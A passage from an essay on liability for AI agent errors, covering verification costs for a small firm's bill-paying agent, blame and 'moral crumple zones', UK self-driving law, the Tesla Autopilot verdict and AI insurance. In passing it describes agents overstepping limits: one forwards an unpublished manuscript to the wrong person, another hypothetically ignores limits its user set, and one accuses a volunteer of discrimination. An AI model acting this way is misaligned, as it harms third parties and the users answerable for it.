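| Nothing | None | 5 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Every payment | 16 h 40 min | 2 | $1,600 | $2,600 |
| A random 10% | 1 h 40 min | 4.7 | $3,760 | $3,860 |
| Payments above $1,000 | 3 h 20 min | 4.4 | $2,320 | $2,520 |

Random sampling recovers very little money. It mainly serves to measure how often the agent goes wrong, and 50 payments are too few even for that, because the owner would have only about a 26% chance of finding even one error. Checking the large payments prevents 70% of the losses that full review would, in a fifth of the time. But it misses more than twice as many errors, including the timber merchant's duplicate if that bill is under $1,000. A dishonest supplier who learned the limit could also send bills just below it.

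Checking a payment is worthwhile when e × d × its amount is more than the cost of the check. If a check costs $2, the owner should check only bills above about $333. If a better agent made only one error in 1,000 payments, that threshold would rise to about $3,333, and checking most of this firm's bills would cost more than it saved. The threshold would rise further if the owner noticed a smaller share of errors because they had become rare. As the agent improves, the owner has less reason to do the checks that the contract still requires.

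These figures assume the owner checks before the payments go out. If the owner checks afterwards and can recover only half of the wrong payments, full review takes just as long, but the losses rise from $1,600 to $2,800.

The agent's value depends on how long the work takes without it. Suppose the owner takes five minutes to handle each bill by hand and makes two mistakes a year. If the owner instead spends two minutes reviewing each bill the agent handles, the agent saves 25 hours a year, worth $1,500, or $1,260 after a $20 monthly subscription. The saving disappears when a check takes about four and a half minutes, which it easily could if the owner has to search through old invoices for every possible duplicate. If the owner checked nothing, the extra errors would cost slightly more than the agent saved. Showing earlier bills beside the new one would shorten each check, but only the provider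 can build that screen.

### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers have been arguing about the same calculation. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, proposes that any efficiency a lawyer gains from AI correspondingly increases the need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He reasons that AI is disconnected from reality and hard to inspect, while lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and must not mislead a court. He calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

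Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument isn't based on new empirical evidence, and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on some parts of a case, not all of them. The arithmetic mostly supports that objection, because a faster agent doesn't necessarily make each check take longer. The saving disappears only where checking takes about as long as the work itself, as it does when a lawyer has to repeat the research to find out what an AI left out. Confirming that a cited case exists takes much less time than finding a suitable one.

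Yuvaraj has a stronger case on whether the lawyer is free to check less. The building firm's owner can decide that a $200 bill isn't worth two minutes of checking, but a lawyer can't skip the minor citations in a court filing for the same reason, because the lawyer's signature covers all of them.

For other work, the ABA's Opinion 512 lets a lawyer check less if earlier testing has shown that a tool is reliable. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that many lawyers can't run such a test, so they must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. In the terms used above, they don't know e. Even a lawyer who has measured e may not be able to rely on the figure for long, because a model's performance can change while its name and version stay the same.

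## When should the provider answer for errors instead of the user?

The owner of the building firm will miss some of the agent's errors however carefully they check, and under most current contracts the firm pays for those too. Some critics call this unfair and others inefficient. The two complaints can lead to different remedies, because a person may deserve no blame for missing an error and still be the right one to pay for it.

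### Blame for the nearest person

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted, and headlines blamed human error despite the missing indicator.

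*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how a person can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, the nearest human operator can protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame after an accident.

Rules can assign blame to the human in advance. Elish notes that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although pilots are known to be bad at sudden takeovers. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so under the standard only the pilot can be at fault. A contract that tells users to confirm every action shifts blame to them in much the same way.

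Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them, and partly because the technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses. An agent's user may get less sympathy than those technicians, because a log makes it seem that the user could have known. Elish relies on a few well-known cases and writes about public perceptions, not legal liability.

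The philosopher David Danks sees signs of the same problem in hospitals. In University of Virginia's *Q&A*, he describes radiologists who must sign every AI diagnosis without having time to second-guess it. He says this solves the accountability problem "only by making humans the perpetual scapegoats", though he gives no figures for how common it is. He would prefer AI companies to bear some of the liability, through product liability law or negotiated contracts. Someone paying $20 a month for an agent can't negotiate such a contract the way a hospital can.

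### Mistakes that nobody answers for

Koopman worries about a different outcome, in which a company attributes a person's mistake to the machine. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a tram whose driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The company moves the driver to a remote office and replaces the pedals with two buttons. Later, the software handles most lights itself and asks the driver only when it is unsure of the colour. Finally, the company keeps the same technology but renames the driver a "remote assistant" and says the software makes all the driving decisions. If the assistant presses "go" at a red light, the company can now claim no driver was careless.

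In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider fell but was apparently not injured.

The job title matters because someone injured by a careless driver can sue for negligence, while someone injured by a faulty product may have to prove a defect. In Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Koopman calls the second kind of case "much more expensive" and harder to win. Koopman, an engineer, overstates the legal distinction, since people can also sue manufacturers for negligence. But showing that somebody pressed "go" at a red light is certainly easier than finding a flaw in how a company trained a model.

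Making the provider answer for errors can therefore leave a victim worse off if they can get compensation only by arguing that the product had a technical defect. Suppose the building firm's agent came with a guarantee against "software faults", and one of the provider's staff wrongly cleared the timber merchant's second bill. To learn whether the guarantee applied, the owner would have to find out what had happened inside the provider's business. A guarantee against wrong payments, whatever their cause, would avoid this.

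### Does a duty require the ability to perform it?

The moral principle behind Elish's complaint is often put as "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Htin similarly argues that a regulator that requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to break the law. If a hospital buys an AI because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, doctors can't check its findings by eye, however careful they are.

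The principle leaves open when the person must have been able to act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She couldn't have caught that message as it went out, so on one philosophical account she has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that she could have acted earlier, when she set the agent's limits and decided how to inspect its work. She owes the manuscript's author an explanation, even if she took every reasonable precaution and deserves no blame. If she set sensible limits and the agent ignored them, the provider owes an explanation as well.

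This is persuasive when the user's earlier choices could have made a difference. It is less persuasive when the owner can't see or change the provider's setting for detecting duplicates, and their only real choice was whether to use the product. If that choice makes the owner answerable for everything, the principle leaves almost no errors for the provider to answer for. Baum and colleagues partly avoid this problem by arguing that organisations should not yet deploy high-risk agents that nobody can oversee effectively.

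"Ought implies can" limits whom we may blame and who can owe a duty to detect errors, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the loss. People often agree to pay for losses they can't prevent, as when a parent guarantees a student's rent.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will then take the precautions that are worth their cost. Htin applies this to AI and argues that a developer can make a model easier to check for much less than its users would together spend checking it.

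The building firm's earlier figures show how the answer depends on the detection rate. Its five wrong payments a year cost $4,000 in total, and reviewing every payment takes $1,000 of the owner's time. Suppose the provider could instead compare each bill with earlier ones and have its staff check any that look doubtful. This would cost $1,500 per customer and catch 75% of the errors.

| Who checks | Share of errors caught | Cost of checking | Remaining losses | Total |
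|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Owner | 80% | $1,000 | $800 | $1,800 |
| Owner | 60% | $1,000 | $1,600 | $2,600 |
| Owner | 40% | $1,000 | $2,400 | $3,400 |
| Owner | 14% | $1,000 | $3,440 | $4,440 |
| Provider | 75% | $1,500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

The owner can avoid errors more cheaply than the provider only by catching more than 62.5% of them. If the owner catches 14%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the review costs more than it saves. If the provider is already checking, a full review by the owner can at best break even, because it costs $1,000 and can save no more than $1,000.

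Scale also favours the provider. Suppose the $1,500 is one customer's share of a system that costs $150,000 a year to run for 100 customers. If the total cost stays the same for 1,000 customers, each share falls to $150, and the owner would have to catch more than 96% of the errors to be the cheaper avoider.

But the provider won't catch 75% of every kind of error. It can spot duplicate bills by comparing them with the earlier invoices it holds, but it doesn't know whether the timber arrived, which the owner can check by looking in the yard. Calabresi's test could therefore put the loss from duplicate bills on the provider and the loss from undelivered timber on the owner, within the same product.

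### The case for leaving the loss with users

Users decide what an agent is for. Sebastian Heyneman, for example, chose to let an agent negotiate for him while he slept. Users also know things that a provider can't. Two identical bills from a timber merchant may be a mistake or two instalments, depending on an agreement the user made over the phone. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that American agency law can already hold people liable for harm caused by their own negligence in choosing or supervising a human agent.

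Full cover would also be expensive. In the example, the provider would need another $2,500 a year from the building firm, or about $208 a month on top of a $20 subscription. Careful customers would subsidise careless ones, and the firms with the messiest accounts would be the most eager to buy, raising the price further. Small companies and open-source developers might be unable to offer cover at all. Htin calls strict liability for unforeseeable risks "an onerous tax on innovation". If the product disappeared as a result, the owner would go back to paying bills by hand and would still make mistakes.

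People who bear no loss also tend to take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Interface warns that users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents if they believed they were "off the hook". An owner whose losses were fully covered would have little reason to keep the supplier list up to date.

These arguments are convincing for the things users choose, such as the task, the spending limit and the suppliers, but weaker for errors in the agent's own work. The user's knowledge of the business doesn't help if the product never shows the relevant bills. The price objection also leaves out the $4,000 a year the owner already loses, which isn't included in the subscription price. On these figures, $2,500 for cover is the better deal, although a firm with few errors might reasonably refuse it.

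Insurers have long dealt with careless customers by making them pay the first part of each loss. The owner could likewise bear the first $100 of any wrong payment, and the full amount of any payment to a supplier they had failed to vet. Moral hazard also affects providers. A company that pays nothing when its agent errs has less reason to build a screen that shows possible duplicates side by side. None of these writers measures either effect, so it's unclear which is larger.

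### Britain's law on self-driving cars

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for the driving from a person to a company. Under the Act, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately, so a carmaker can't rely on a watchful driver to make its system safe enough. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator is to be responsible for "the detection of, and response to, problems".

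The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. They are still responsible for what they control, such as where they leave the car parked or whether they set off when it is obviously in a dangerous state. If the car signals them to take over, this immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out.

However, the government must set requirements designed to make that handover possible. The user must be able to perceive the request and have long enough to respond, and the car must cope safely if they don't respond. If an offence results from the car's failure to cope, the user keeps the immunity. A user who takes over during an emergency that the car created is also protected, unless they drive worse than a careful and competent driver would have in that situation.

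The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim promptly and then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act holds the company to account mainly through regulators, who can fine it, order it to provide redress, or suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. The company doesn't simply become the defendant in a dangerous driving case.

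These protections are not yet available to British drivers. The government can't authorise a car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026 and that full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. A permit scheme for passenger services already came into force in May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it. Wilson's *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (2026) reports that Wayve and Uber have launched a robotaxi service in London, but it is supervised.

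### Mercedes and Tesla

Carmakers have also made different choices about responsibility without waiting for a new law. When Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022, it said it would accept responsibility for crashes that the system caused while the driver was using it properly. The driver could look away from the road but had to take over within about ten seconds if asked. The promise covered a narrow range of driving, because Drive Pilot worked only in slow traffic on certain motorways and in good conditions.

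Tesla's Autopilot worked on many more roads, but the driver had to watch the whole time. Elish quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who described a 2015 release as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off" but insisted that drivers remained responsible.

A jury in Miami examined that arrangement in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped enable McGee's inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

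The jurors assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla (Parameter, *Tesla TSLA stock federal judge upholds 243m Autopilot crash verdict*) and the rest to McGee, who had already settled. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Tesla argued that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). In February 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

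An appeal is pending. In July, business groups told the appeals court that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt non-standard features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

Under the verdict, the driver still had a duty to watch the road and bore two-thirds of the responsibility. But the verdict suggests that telling users to pay attention may not protect a company whose design encourages inattention. A software provider that advertises an agent as independent and makes its approval screen easy to click through could face a similar argument, although juries may be less moved by a lost payment than by a death.

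Mercedes's experience gives some support to the worry that useful products will disappear. In January 2026, the press reported that the company was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Legal claims weren't among the reported reasons, and the system's extra sensors were themselves expensive.

### Moving liability as agents become more autonomous

Interface wants liability for software agents to follow the British approach to self-driving cars. It acknowledges that a British regulator will have assessed a self-driving car before its user gets any immunity, while nobody authorises agents in this way. Interface therefore thinks that users should still have to take care in choosing an agent and deciding how to use it.

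Interface also expects its proposal to improve products. If the most autonomous agents carried more liability, developers might prefer to sell agents with approval steps for actions such as payments. That would help if users caught errors at those steps. But a developer could add a prompt that people approve almost automatically, moving the liability back to the user without stopping many errors.

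Kolt identifies the reverse problem. If liability depends on control, someone who runs an agent can reduce their liability by controlling it less. He would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The answer to both is often the provider, which has the safety test results and can change the agent's design. But the second question departs from Calabresi's test, because a rich company isn't always the one that could have avoided the loss cheaply.

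Kolt also considers how much care the law should require. Agency law holds people with special skills to a higher standard, so an agent built for accounting might have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant that also pays bills. This could lead companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid making specialised agents, leaving them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety. One solution would be to set the standard by the job the provider advertises, so that a general assistant sold as able to pay invoices would have to meet the standard for that job.

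### Guarantees and insurance for agents

Some providers have taken on part of the risk without a change in the law. For example, Magnetic offers a refund of its tax-preparation fee and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, although the refund is worth far less to a customer than the insurance.

Specialist insurers have also entered the market. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. A policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. But it might not cover the 5% of errors the business expected at the start, which could include the timber merchant's duplicate. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and tests for agents.

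Other insurers are limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, so the building firm's owner can't assume that an ordinary business policy will cover an agent's mistakes.

Insurance can also make products safer. Htin explains that a company will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than it saves in premiums, and that an insurer with many customers can see patterns of failure that each company would miss or hide. This works best when the provider buys the policy, because the provider can change the agent. Users who buy their own policies may set lower spending limits to reduce their premiums, but they can't improve the approval screen.

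### Answering for a role that people can perform

A middle position would hold people responsible only for performing reasonably in a role that people have been shown to be able to perform. The user would always answer for the task, the permissions and the information they supplied. Before also making users responsible for catching a type of error, the provider would have to show that ordinary users catch enough of those errors in ordinary working conditions. The provider would bear the loss from errors that a reasonably careful user misses.

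Several of the proposals above already contain parts of this. The British Act requires the user to take over only alongside requirements that make the takeover possible, and it holds the user to the standard of a careful and competent driver. Koopman excuses a car's supervisor for dangers that a reasonable driver could not have countered in time. Htin would presume a developer negligent when its AI causes an unexplained harm, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard.

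For the building firm, the provider might plant 50 duplicates among the normal bills of several similar firms. Suppose the owners catch 40 of them when the screen shows earlier invoices beside the new one, but only seven when it doesn't. With the better screen, an owner who approved the timber merchant's second bill without looking at the comparison would bear the loss, but one who looked and reasonably concluded that it was for another delivery would not. With the poorer screen, the provider would pay for the duplicate.

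Calabresi's test gives one possible answer to how many errors are enough. It sets the threshold at the rate where the user becomes the cheaper checker, which was 62.5% in the earlier example. That rate depends on the provider's costs, which customers can't see, so a regulator or insurer might have to set it. A rate based on average costs would be too low for errors that could kill someone.

The position has practical problems too. The provider usually holds the log that shows whether the owner looked, and might use it to reject honest claims. Volunteers who know they are in a trial will probably catch more errors than an owner at the end of a long day, so the planted errors need to appear in real work. A new model may make different mistakes, which would make the old result outdated. Small providers would find repeated trials expensive, although an insurer or trade body could run them for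 many companies at once.

People outside the contract need a simpler rule. The volunteer whom an agent accused of discrimination should not have to establish whether the agent's user could reasonably have read the post first. An insurer could compensate him promptly and then recover the money from the user or the provider, as with self-driving cars under the 2018 law.
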